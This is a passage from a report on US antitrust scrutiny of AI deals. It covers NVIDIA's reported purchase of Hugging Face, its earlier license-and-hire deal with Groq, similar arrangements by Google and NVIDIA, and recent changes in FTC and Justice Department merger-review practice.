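### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. By late October the Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI," and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt its competitors (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

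The same company has thus used both structures within a year, and the same agency has examined both deals.

| | Groq | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Non-exclusive license and hiring | Purchase of the company |
| Reported price | $17 billion to $20 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Agreement | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| Main question for officials | Did NVIDIA structure the deal to avoid review? | Would the purchase harm competition? |
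| Timing | NVIDIA announced a product using Groq's technology in March 2026 | NVIDIA expects to close in the first half of 2027 |
| Possible government action | A fine; an attempt to undo the deal is unlikely | A lawsuit to block the purchase before it closes |

NVIDIA's Hugging Face deal is clearly an acquisition, and its price is far above the $535.5 million threshold, so the companies must file for premerger review unless an exemption applies. Officials can study how developers use the platform, and whether NVIDIA would have reason to favor its own chips there, while Hugging Face is still a separate company with its staff in place. Nine months after the Groq deal, officials were still asking whether NVIDIA should have reported it, and Groq's founder had long since moved to NVIDIA.

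The department's questions do not mean it will oppose the Hugging Face purchase. It declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence," the White House's term for AI. The department has also been investigating NVIDIA more broadly since the Biden administration, covering its deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, so some of the attention may have more to do with NVIDIA's existing power than with Hugging Face.

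The purchase also suggests that large AI companies don't always choose a license to avoid review, since NVIDIA accepted a review that could last until mid-2027. Hugging Face is valuable largely because so many developers already use it, and NVIDIA could not have acquired that user base by hiring engineers and taking a non-exclusive license. With Mechanize and Contextual AI, Google mainly wanted a small team and its tools, so it gives up much less by licensing and hiring instead of buying the company.

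Companies were still combining licenses with hiring that summer. On August 22, Wallstreetcn reported that NVIDIA planned to pay $6 billion to license models from the AI startup Poolside, invest another $1 billion and take on more than 100 employees. Under the FTC staff's view, the payment for a non-exclusive license would not require an HSR filing. The investment could require one if it bought voting shares, and that filing would notify officials of at least part of the arrangement.

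### Rules and reviews since May

As of December 5, 2026, the FTC does not appear to have proposed a rule covering license-and-hire deals. The Fifth Circuit has paused the appeal over the longer HSR form until December 31. Even if the FTC proposed a rule before then, companies would be unlikely to face a new duty to report these deals before 2027.

In September, 许 still relied on FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's January interview for the agency's position and did not mention the guidance Ferguson had suggested might follow.

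The Justice Department has meanwhile made ordinary merger reviews easier for companies. In July, it returned to narrower second requests and introduced a new model timing agreement, a contract in which the merging companies and officials set the schedule of an investigation. Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* reports that the department wanted its staff to focus on the key issues early. Lawyers at the firm Paul Weiss see the changes as friendlier to business than the previous administration's policy, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*.

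These changes could reduce the appeal of license-and-hire deals. If Google expected a purchase to clear in a month or two, it would have less reason to license a startup's technology instead of buying the company. But Google could not count on a short review, and a competitor could make the researchers a better offer even within 30 days.

The FTC also now challenges mergers exclusively in federal court, and Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that Ferguson warned companies against resisting the change. The agency could previously bring a case before its own administrative judge, with the commissioners deciding any appeal. If it challenged a license-and-hire deal as a merger under the new policy, it would have to convince a federal judge that hiring a team and licensing its technology amounts to an acquisition, without a prior ruling from its commissioners.
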